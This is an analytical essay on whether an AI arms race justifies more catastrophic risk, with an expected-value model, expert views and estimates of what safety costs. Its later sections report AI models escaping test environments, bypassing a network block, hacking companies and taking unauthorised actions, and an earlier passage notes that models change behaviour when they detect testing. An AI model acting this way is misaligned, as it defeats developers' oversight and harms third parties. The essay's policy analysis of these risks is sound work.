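# Whether an arms race justifies taking more risk in AI development

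## The argument that a rival's progress justifies more risk

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of the leading ones are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Several frontier developers openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that does most cognitive work at least as well as the most competent people, and then superintelligence, which would far surpass people. Governments are interested because these systems also have military uses.

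Safety work covers several different activities. Staff test a model for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour before release. They secure the trained parameters, or weights, against theft, since anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. Researchers study alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intended, and look for ways to keep control of a system whose goals have turned out wrong. Developers also sometimes hold a model back until somebody understands it better.

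Much of this takes time. *A Race to Extinction* (Harvard International Review, 2023) gives the example of an AI trained to pick strawberries that may really have learned to pick the nearest red object. Its trainers find out only when it meets a red pepper, because both rules lead it to pick strawberries. Testing current models is harder still because they can frequently tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour accordingly, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out. Alignment experiments also use chips that could otherwise be training the next model.

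The race argument is that a developer or state should accept more risk of catastrophe because a rival would otherwise get the technology first. Catastrophe here means an outcome ruinous for all sides, such as losing control of an advanced AI system. The argument starts from the safety–speed trade-off, which is the amount of time or capability a developer gives up for a given reduction in that risk. The trade-off is favorable when a week of testing removes most of the danger, and unfavorable when a year's delay removes very little.

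### Arms races and other kinds of competition

An arms race is a competition in which rivals build up or improve weapons, or technology of military value, each partly in response to the other. Scholars of strategy have never agreed on a definition, and some would drop the term. *A Misleading Metaphor* (Costlow, Peters and Balzer, 2023) recalls that the strategist Colin Gray, who wrote a widely used definition in 1971, looked back over 25 years of work in the field and concluded that nobody could define an arms race usefully. The paper itself objects to the term because states arm for domestic reasons as well as foreign ones. Soviet officials later said that the Soviet buildup was driven mostly by a military-industrial commission that wanted steady production. The definition given here allows for domestic reasons because it requires only some response to the rival, but that also makes it less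 useful for predicting the rival's next move.

Commercial competition can produce the same haste when no weapon is involved, but different people bear the loss. Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, remarked in Time in May 2023 that most people may not much care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune might care a great deal. A company that cuts its testing to protect its market share cannot justify that by appealing to national survival, even if its home country is in an arms race.

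Politicians often picture a third kind of race, with a single finish line, and the Trump administration has likened AI to the space race. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) object that AI has no equivalent of the Moon landing, a moment at which one side has won. Both sides will keep accumulating capabilities, and knowledge leaks between them. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and disclosed little about its methods, but four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1.

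The best candidate for a finish line is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. If the gains compounded fast enough, the first developer to get there might obtain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on all rivals. Arbel and Tokson expect that diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity would let competitors catch up. Whether the first developer would gain such an advantage is unresolved, and much of the race argument depends on it.

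### The five premises

Supporters seldom set the argument out step by step. Written out, it has five premises.

1. A rival is racing, and could get the technology first.
2. The rival's victory would be much worse than one's own.
3. Safety costs enough speed to change who wins.
4. Unilateral restraint, meaning slowing down or stopping without a matching commitment from the rival, would not bring about the rival's restraint.
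5. The winner can turn its lead (the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival) into lasting power or into safety.

The conclusion needs all five premises. If there is no rival, a developer can take as long as it likes and still come first. If a rival's victory would be about as good as the developer's own, rushing risks a catastrophe for the sake of prestige and revenue. If the safeguard takes a week and the developer has a year's lead, dropping it only adds danger. If the rival would slow down in return, the developer can be cautious without losing ground. If the loser can copy the winner's achievement within months, winning does not justify much risk.

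The argument is weak if each premise is only partly true, because the doubts multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that skipping a round of tests raises a developer's chance of coming first by ten percentage points. If there is an even chance that the lead would be lost before anyone could use it, the gain falls to five points. If there is also an even chance that the rival would have delayed too had the developer run the tests, the gain falls to two and a half. That gain must then be scaled down according to how much better the developer's victory would be than the rival's, while the danger from the skipped tests remains the same.

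The claim that a rival's victory would be worse can rest on two fears. The rival might build the technology safely and then use its power badly, or it might be careless and lose control, which would ruin everyone, including its own citizens. If the fear is of carelessness, each safeguard that a careful developer drops to stay ahead makes it more like the rival and removes some of the reason for wanting it to win.

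Harold Brown, the US defense secretary in the late 1970s, put the claim about restraint in a well-known line about the Soviet Union: "When we build, they build. When we cut, they build." Costlow and colleagues cite the line with approval and add that China has been expanding its nuclear forces quickly even though the American stockpile has shrunk by more than 80 percent since the fall of the Berlin Wall. But in their history, China also kept a small arsenal for half a century while the two superpowers built enormous ones. This is a problem for the race argument because it shows that a rival may decline to race.

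### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team (Kannegieter, 2024), wrote the fullest version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript published in June 2024. His case that a lead brings lasting power rests on an analogy with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, but a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligent researchers would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be equally decisive. He thought the leader could probably even find and disable an enemy's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers. The Gulf War shows what a lead of decades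 is worth against an army without nuclear weapons, but it is no evidence for his forecast that AI could make a much shorter lead as decisive.

He thought a Chinese victory would be intolerable because it might be permanent. A dictator with a robotic army and police force would no longer have to fear a coup or a revolt. He called an international safety treaty "fanciful", because if a few months' head start decides the outcome, each side has a strong temptation to cheat and good reason to fear that the other will. He was more guarded than his tone suggests about whether China was racing. He wrote about what would follow once the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", and urged Americans to plan on the assumption that it would.

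Aschenbrenner wanted the American laboratories to tighten their security at once, since China could otherwise steal the key algorithms. He valued a lead partly because the United States could "cash in" some of it for safety. He imagined delaying for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion (a burst of rapid self-improvement by AI systems) to get further assurances. Such a pause would use up a quarter of a two-year lead, and with a two-month lead it would let the rival move ahead. Once an American victory was certain, he expected Washington to offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety norms and a ban on proliferation. Using some of the lead for safety would therefore leave less of it for bargaining.

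Five months later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked it to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. MeriTalk reported that this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations. The commission gave little evidence that a rival was close behind, at least in the sentence that appears in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. It described the two countries as "neck and neck" in emerging technologies in general, with the leader varying from one to another, but did not say there who was ahead in AGI or whether China was trying to build it.

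The Trump administration made the race its policy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by stating that America is in a race for global dominance in AI. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the argument most bluntly. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying, while ordering AI into a range of military systems, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Democrats have used the argument's premises too. Senator Chuck Schumer warned that a country behind China in AI would fall behind economically, militarily, scientifically and educationally. In September 2026 Donald Trump said that whoever wins AI wins, and that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. His second claim weakens the first as a reason to take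 more risk, because the more secure the lead, the less likely any particular safeguard is to lose it.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in *The Future is for Everyone*, published by Meta on 10 August 2026, that any policy delaying American model releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership, and that a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable". He thought falling behind overall would almost certainly be a bigger and longer-lasting security problem than any specific problem that arises in developing AI. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the essay came out days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

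Zuckerberg also conceded that if American laboratories extend their lead by more than a few months, taking more time over new risks may lead to safer solutions. Many supporters of racing leave this out. On his account, the right amount of caution depends on the size of the lead. But he also wrote that competitors copy innovations within months, which makes a two-month lead valuable for selling products but much less clearly a source of lasting power.

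### What the critics reply

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, December 2022) describes two responses to the fear that someone will build a machine that destroys humanity. People can try to build a harmless one first, or they can try to prevent anyone from building the dangerous one. Grace thought prevention deserved at least some consideration. In *Time*, she explained why the comparison with weapons may fail. In the classic arms race, both sides spend more and neither gains, but whoever stops loses. With AI, the winner may be the AI itself, so rushing can be the losing move even for a selfish player. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person decides to sprint because he trusts himself to sprint more carefully than Bob.

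In her later essay, *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) responds to the objection that developers are plainly racing, whatever anyone calls it. She argues that a room full of people playing chess is not a chess tournament if all the prizes are for checkers. People may race even when the incentives do not reward speed. This matters because supporters use the race to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss negotiation as hopeless, and both arguments require that the incentives reward speed. Grace has not shown that they reward slowness, and in *Time* she claimed only that they might, but the burden of proof belongs with those who want to take risks on other people's behalf.

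In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues made the broader argument that a race to superintelligence exposes the United States to the risks of losing the race, provoking a war, and losing control of the AI.

The danger of losing is the weakest of these reasons for restraint. A country can also lose by holding back, so the danger counts against racing only if racing makes defeat more likely or worse. Rendall and colleagues offer a reason to think it might. They judge that China does not clearly appear to be racing to superintelligence at present, but may feel compelled to start if the American story of a race takes hold.

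Their argument that the race could lead to war is more detailed. Faster military AI leaves less time for decisions in a crisis and could tempt a weaker nuclear power to automate its launch decisions. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so both sides might enter a confrontation expecting to win. And a state that saw its rival about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. They acknowledge that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to picture either nuclear power going to war over data centres that look harmless. They put more weight on the chance that the race would worsen a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

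They consider loss of control the new danger, and potentially the worst. They accept the racers' central point that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely. But they see this as an argument against racing, because competitors who put enormous value on being first will cut the time and resources for alignment research. No state gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so they recommend that the United States share its safety findings even without a treaty, as it once shared with the Soviet Union the technology that prevents unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

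Critics of Aschenbrenner's plan say it depends on too many things going right. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses, and then want a safety regime. An American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. These objections concern what a lead could achieve, and they don't refute his point that a developer with no lead has little room to pause.

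### Three different conclusions

People who accept the premises draw different conclusions. Hegseth concludes that the country should take more risk. Others, including the lobbyists who cited China in support of a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, conclude that developers should bear fewer safety costs. Zuckerberg asks for different safety measures: he wants developers to give the government intermediate versions of new models during training, along with engineers to help harden critical systems, so that defenders can prepare without delaying the release. Aschenbrenner calls for a particular kind of safety spending, on tighter laboratory security, which protects the lead as well as the public.

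A developer can adopt either of these positions without the other. It can spend as much as before and take more risk by releasing sooner, or save money at no extra risk by dropping a test that never caught anything. Accepting more risk to win requires all five premises, while choosing the quicker of two equally protective safeguards requires none of them, since even a developer without rivals would prefer it. A race only increases the disadvantage of using the slower safeguard.

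The argument then depends on whether the quick safeguard protects against the same danger. Zuckerberg's proposals could plausibly protect against hackers, because defenders who get a model early can repair the weaknesses it finds. They do much less about a model that escapes its developer's control, which could happen before any release. For that danger, he relies on many AI agents, serving different people, to keep one another in check, and on laboratories to watch self-improving systems closely and adjust if they see signs of harmful behaviour. If adjusting meant stopping for a while, the laboratories would face the month's delay he had hoped to avoid.

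## How large a risk a better chance of winning can justify

A developer that skips a safeguard to get ahead raises both its chance of winning and the chance of ruin. The simplest way to work out how much extra risk the better chance of winning justifies is to consider only one side's decision and assume that the rival won't react to it.

Let p be the side's chance of finishing first. If it wins, the risk of catastrophe is r, and if the rival wins, the risk is r′. Score catastrophe as 0 and the side's own safe win as 1. The rival's safe win then has a score of L, which most people would put somewhere in between. The gap between L and 1 is the side's enmity, meaning how much worse it rates the rival's safe success than its own. The expected value of the race for this side is

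p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − r′)L

Now suppose that cutting safety raises p by g and r by d. The extra wins add g(1 − r). They replace defeats that were also worth something, which takes away g(1 − r′)L. Every win now carries the extra danger, including the wins the side would have had anyway, and that takes away (p + g)d. The cut is worth making only if d is smaller than

g[(1 − r) − (1 − r′)L] / (p + g)

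Suppose a side could raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6, and the risk of disaster starts at 10% whoever wins. The extra risk it can accept depends on L, the value it places on a safe win by its rival relative to a safe win of its own. It can accept up to 7.5 more percentage points of risk if L is 0.5, but only 1.5 if L is 0.9. If the rival is careless and its risk is 30%, the limit for an L of 0.5 rises from 7.5 to 9.2 points, because losing is more likely to end in disaster.

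| Value of the rival's safe win (L) | Rival's risk (r′) | Largest justified rise in own risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 15 points |
| 0.5 | 10% | 7.5 points |
| 0.9 | 10% | 1.5 points |
| 0.5 | 30% | 9.2 points |
| 0.9 | 30% | 4.5 points |

These are break-even figures, so a side that takes on the full amount is no better off than before. They also depend on the side's initial chance of winning, because its extra risk matters only if it wins, and a laggard probably won't. With L at 0.5 and both risks at 10%, a laggard whose chance of winning rises from 0.1 to 0.2 can justify 22.5 extra percentage points of risk, while a leader going from 0.8 to 0.9 can justify only 5.

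The rival can make the same calculation. If both sides cut safety, so that p returns to 0.5 and both risks rise to 17.5%, the value of the race to each side falls from 0.675 to 0.619. The temptation to cut safety is clearer when the cut is smaller. If one side alone adds 3 points of risk to raise its chance of winning by ten points, its expected value rises from 0.675 to 0.702, but if the other side follows, both end up at about 0.653. Whether rivals end up there depends on the equilibrium between them, which one side's calculation is not enough to determine.

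### How bad a rival's victory would be

A side that sets L at 0.5 is indifferent between certain defeat by a rival who keeps the technology under control and a gamble with equal chances of its own safe victory and catastrophe. At 0.9, it would refuse the gamble if the chance of catastrophe were more than one in ten.

The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implies an L below zero. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. In the worked example, an official who accepts ten extra percentage points of risk to raise p by ten points must set L at a third or lower.

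Some formal work rates defeat even lower. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), on the use of AI chips to enforce agreements, models decisive defeat by a rival as being as bad as nuclear war or disempowerment by AI. The paper concedes that this is probably unrealistic, since states would likely prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AIs. It adds that a milder view of defeat could make racing more tempting, compared with keeping to an agreement, when the risk of catastrophe is low. The formula implies the opposite because it compares racing with letting a determined rival win, and a more bearable defeat leaves less to avoid.

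A side can think defeat terrible and still have a high L if it thinks extinction far worse. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows the harm from catastrophe to exceed the whole benefit of winning. Suppose the winner takes everything, so that victory is worth 1 and defeat 0, and catastrophe is worth −1. Defeat is then halfway between catastrophe and victory, so L is 0.5. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, at −9, L is 0.9. Someone who wants to justify a large risk therefore has to show that defeat is bad even when compared with human extinction, not only when compared with victory.

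Life after a Chinese victory is a matter of speculation. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tentatively expects average welfare under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) to be fairly high. Rulers who knew nobody could overthrow them might have less reason to police speech, although the post notes that entrenched authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed their control. It still favors an American lead, because a liberal society seems more likely to keep making moral progress, and over a very long future the difference between a good world and an excellent one could be astronomical. The post mostly counts welfare, so a reader who values democracy for its own sake would view a Chinese victory less favorably.

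If outcomes are compared with an astronomically good future, a comfortable life under the CCP can rate almost as low as extinction. Few of the citizens who would bear the risk judge their own lives by that standard. One commenter on the post was torn but leaned slightly towards a CCP-dominated future, partly because they thought the Western model of government might not survive AGI either.

That comment points to a weakness in the scale, which treats the side's own safe win as the best outcome. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) warns, as other critics of racing do, that even a safe victory could end democracy at home. If that prospect makes one's own victory worth a tenth less, the score for a defeat rises from 0.5 to about 0.56, and the justified risk falls from 7.5 points to 6.7.

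Davidson (2025) suggests in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he presents as a rough research note, that future AI systems may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected human would. If so, a dictator armed with AI could be worse than an AI that had taken over, at least if the AI left people alive. This strengthens the case for racing only if the dictator is more likely to come from the rival's side.

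A rival can also be dangerous because it is careless, which affects r′ but not L. A comment on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, says people tend to consider the morals of national leaders before asking whether a country's laboratories are likely to produce an aligned system at all. The forum post on a CCP future predicts that a Chinese leader would put less effort into alignment, since most work on the problem has come from the West. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, also on LessWrong, argues nearly the reverse, that a party preoccupied with holding on to power might see a data centre full of superhuman minds as an invasion threat and control it tightly. But the essay also warns, citing Chernobyl, that officials might ignore a fault to avoid looking like troublemakers. Neither essay estimates r′ or gives much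 reason to set it three times as high as one's own risk.

### When the risks depend on the race

The formula still works if the two risks have a common cause. If alignment turns out to be hard for everyone, r and r′ are both higher, but only one side finishes first, so a side can still use its average estimate of each risk. The calculation goes wrong if the risks depend on how close the race is or on what the side itself does.

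According to a comment in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, a Chinese victory would probably come in a tight race, which probably means more corner-cutting and more danger from misaligned AI. Some of the danger people attribute to a Chinese victory therefore comes from the close finish, and would also be present in an American victory by the same margin. A ten-point gain in p is also worth most in a close race, since a side with a long lead would win without it. The formula should therefore use the risks of close races. If both risks are 30% rather than 10%, the added risk that the gain can justify falls from 7.5 points to 5.8.

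The side's own conduct can also change r′. Suppose the rival responds to the cut in safety by adding 7.5 points to its own risk, without regaining its lost chance of winning. The first side can then justify only 5 extra points of risk.

The formula also assumes that the loser does no harm. This may be its most doubtful assumption, because a model can escape from a developer that is running second. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes instead that a catastrophe at any leading laboratory destroys the stakes of all of them. In the worked example, if each side poses a 10% risk whoever finishes first, Gan's assumption lowers the limit from 7.5 points to 5.6. For the laggard whose chance rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the limit falls from 22.5 points to 7.5, so most of the risk the formula allowed it depended on assuming that its risk-taking would not matter if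 it lost.

The formula also omits the danger of war, which *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists among the dangers of racing. A war would ruin a side whether it was about to win or lose the race, so any extra chance of war reduces the value of both winning and losing.

### Acting without an estimate

Well-informed people give very different figures for the risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, gave a 20% probability of catastrophe in 2023, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, assuming AI comes to outperform people at every task.

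Modellers have to pick a number from this range. Gan uses 75% for development at full speed, taken from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and 25% as a lower case. Gan describes these inputs as judgments rather than estimates. Roussel and colleagues use 15% for a state that races, citing expert surveys. They call this figure evidence-based but acknowledge large uncertainty, and they show no calculation deriving it from the survey answers.

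The formula requires the change in risk from a particular decision, whereas these figures estimate the overall risk. A developer deciding whether to drop a month of testing has to know how much danger that month removes, and someone who believes the overall risk is 10% could think the answer is a twentieth of a percentage point or five points. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that researchers have described the paths from loss of control to catastrophe only in general terms, and that losing control need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. Physicists on the Manhattan Project could at least try to calculate whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but nobody has equations of that kind for AI.

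Rendall and colleagues argue against setting the risk aside for that reason, because a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses, for example, were hard to conceive of before modern medicine. The argument is sound, but supporters of racing can use it too, because nobody can calculate the chance of a permanent Chinese dictatorship either.

A better procedure is to work backwards. A developer can decide what it thinks of its rival, calculate the largest increase in risk it could justify, and then ask whether it has good grounds to believe that dropping the safeguard would add less than that. The relevant figure is the average of the possible increases, weighted by their probability, rather than the most likely one. Suppose its staff think there is a 90% chance that dropping a test adds one percentage point of risk, and a 10% chance that it adds 30. The average is 3.9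 points, which is acceptable if L is 0.5 but far too much if L is 0.9, although the most likely increase is within both limits.

A developer should also distrust its own optimism. Rendall and colleagues mention the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several developers judge independently whether a step is safe and the least cautious one determines the outcome for everyone. The developer most eager to go ahead is often the one that has underestimated the risk the most. If its competitors have looked at similar evidence and held back, it has a reason to raise its estimate.

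### People who have no say

Almost four in five people live in neither the United States nor China. A catastrophe would harm them too, but the formula gives their lives no separate weight. Gan's model leaves out losses beyond the laboratories' own stakes, and Gan acknowledges that even its coordinated pace is therefore not a social optimum.

In the worked example with L at 0.5, a side that takes the full 7.5 points of extra risk raises the overall chance of catastrophe from 10% to 14.5%. A Brazilian who doesn't care which superpower wins faces 4.5 points of extra danger and gets nothing in return. If the rival is careless, she does benefit from the careful side's better chance of finishing first. With the rival's risk, r′, at 30%, she could accept up to 3.3 extra points of risk from the careful side, while that side could justify 9.2 to itself. The other 5.9 points depend entirely on a preference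 about who wins, which she doesn't share.

Supporters of racing can answer that many outsiders share Washington's fear of a Chinese victory. Someone in Taiwan may fear it more than any American does, and her own L would then justify as much risk as Washington's. Supporters can also point out that states already expose foreigners to danger without their consent, most obviously through nuclear deterrence, and that Beijing will not ask for the Brazilian's consent either. Beijing's failure to ask is a reason to expect danger from China, but it does not mean the Brazilian has consented to the risks Washington takes.

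It is doubtful that even Americans consent to the risk. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on developing it until there is scientific consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in". But a poll is not a vote, and people might answer differently if the question mentioned a Chinese lead.

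Giving every country a veto would be too strict, since it would block nearly any technology with a small chance of disaster, including ones that would benefit the objectors. But a government that wants to justify its risk to outsiders has to give their deaths full weight and use their view of the rival instead of its own. It also has to provide any compensation in advance, for example by sharing safety research, because it could not do so after human extinction.

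### What it is worth to reduce the risk

Ordinary public policy offers a check on these numbers, because governments routinely put a price on small risks of death. Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applied that method to AI. Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes that somebody will develop the technology. His model has no rival in it, only people who divide their income between consumption and efforts to lower a one-off risk of extinction that arrives at the end of a period, usually ten years. They should go on spending until another dollar of consumption is worth as much to them as the extra chance of survival that it could buy. That gives the rule

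spending / consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by one percent. Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum, and he uses a risk of 1% as his benchmark. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, roughly 180 times what the average American consumes in a year. Multiplying 0.01, 1% and 180 gives 1.8%, so on these cautious inputs it could be worth spending close to 1.8% of GDP to reduce the risk.

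His full model gives much larger figures. In the main case, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and a year's GDP would remove half of that part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is half as large, the best level of spending falls to 8.3% of GDP a year. It rises to 29.5% in the main case if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one.

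Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different values for the main inputs, including risks between zero and 2%. The right amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026). Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

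Jones uses Covid-19 as a comparison. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. He concedes that there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. In an earlier paper, he and two colleagues assumed a death rate of 0.44% and found that society would have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic. The comparison is also weak because people who stayed at home in 2020 were partly protecting themselves, whereas spending on AI safety protects even those who don't pay for it. A country willing to give up economic activity in a pandemic may still leave spending on AI safety to others.

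The results do not depend on concern for the distant future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion through standard cost-benefit analysis. They reject the longtermist argument, which gives great weight to people in the far future, as a guide for democratic governments because following it would demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation. The weakest input in Jones's model is the effectiveness of the spending. Nobody has measured how much safety a year's GDP would buy, and the best amount to spend depends so heavily on this that it is zero in some runs.

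Jones measures the cost of safety in money, but in a race the most important drawback may be lost time. If money can lower r without lowering p, a developer should spend it whether or not it has a rival. If safety does slow a developer down, Jones's value for a life can still be used to work out what a given L implies. In the example with L at 0.5, a side that takes the full 7.5 points of extra risk adds 4.5 points to the overall chance of catastrophe. At $10 million a life, that is a loss of $450,000 for each American, or more than five years of GDP per person, in return for a ten-point increase in the chance of winning. With L at 0.9, the same increase can justify a loss of at most about $90,000 each, or roughly one year's GDP per person.

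## What safety costs in time and money

The race argument's third premise, that safety slows development enough to change who wins, is more plausible for some safeguards than for others. Testing and monitoring mostly cost money. Repairing weak security before training continues can take weeks. A ban on letting AI systems build their own successors would stop a whole line of development, perhaps permanently. People who warn that safety measures would mean losing the race often have a halt in mind, while people who call safety cheap are usually thinking of tests.

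### Testing and monitoring

Scott Alexander's blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025) estimates the cost of testing. It considers the bills then under discussion, mainly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. By Alexander's account, the main requirements were that the largest developers publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government about any that could.

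Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests, and Alexander put their yearly budgets at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a company that pays higher salaries. He guessed that GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People who worked at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1% overall. He added perhaps another 1% for outside audits and chips that report their location, which he expected to be the next demands.

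He then compared this with the American lead. By his count the United States had ten times as much compute (the total computing power of its chips) as China, which he equated with a lead of one to two years. If training costs 2% more, an American developer that could have trained a model ten times as big as China's best can train one about 9.8 times as big. The loss can also be expressed in time, on the assumption that compute grows at a steady rate:

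time lost = lead × log(1 + added cost) / log(10)

An added cost of 2% uses up three to six days of the lead, and 10% uses up two to four weeks. Alexander also considers what would happen if his estimate were too low by a factor of ten and ten such measures followed, which would double the cost of training and use up roughly four to seven months.

The estimate assumes that compute largely determines how good a model is, and that Chinese developers don't use it more efficiently. It also treats delay as one more expense. If an outside audit delays a release by six weeks, the developer loses those weeks whether the auditor charges $1 million or $100 million. Alexander's contacts included delay in their 1%, but that figure was their impression.

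Another weakness in Alexander's estimate is that the bills he considered mostly require developers to look for dangers and report them. Fixing the dangers that tests find costs more. Alexander accepts that stricter rules might one day slow American AI substantially, perhaps in the 2030s, when China may have solved its chip shortage. The fear of Chinese ascendancy would then be a relevant objection. He leaves out the cost of a complete pause because most people who want one want China to pause too.

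In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded with a system that watches its most capable models while they use tools and alerts staff to suspicious behaviour. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute (the compute used to run models) that the system monitors. This measure alone exceeds Alexander's 1% if the monitored work uses more than 5% of the company's compute. OpenAI will not charge customers for the overhead, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

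Even so, the formula implies that a 20% overhead on all of a developer's compute would set the developer back one to two months. That delay would not grow if the overhead stayed constant. The delay is real, but much shorter than a lead of a year or more.

Alexander's comparison with chip exports is harder for supporters of racing to answer. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that without smuggling the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026. Smuggling at the usual rate would cut that to ten times, and selling China advanced chips would cut it to about twice. If the whole American advantage fell from ten times to twice, the same conversion gives a loss of eight to seventeen months. Yet David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, opposed safety regulation while working to loosen the export controls. His inconsistency suggests that some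 people who cite China have other reasons for disliking regulation, though it doesn't prove that safety takes little time or money.

Some safeguards could lengthen the American lead. SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect their model weights, and better protection would also keep out Chinese spies. Location reporting would make chip smuggling harder. Alexander also expects that a small disaster would bring panicked, much heavier regulation, so a cheap rule now could save time later. For these reasons, he thinks it is too early to know whether safety rules would slow the United States relative to China.

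### The delays of 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration, despite its talk of a race, asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 so that officials could approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*).

The longer delays followed the attack on Hugging Face. In August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned run on hold, although smaller-scale training continued (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

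According to The Next Web, Anthropic held that week that it did not need to slow down. Two weeks later, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Its models had been involved in two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got past a network block and reached the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. On 28 September, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026,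 *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). In mid-November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still cited the model as an example of the company's restraint and acknowledged that the company's new requirements slow down releases.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced the longest delay with a definite length. It postponed pretraining (the first and usually the largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also paused releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the training delay and that Anthropic will extend it if the safety work is unfinished in January.

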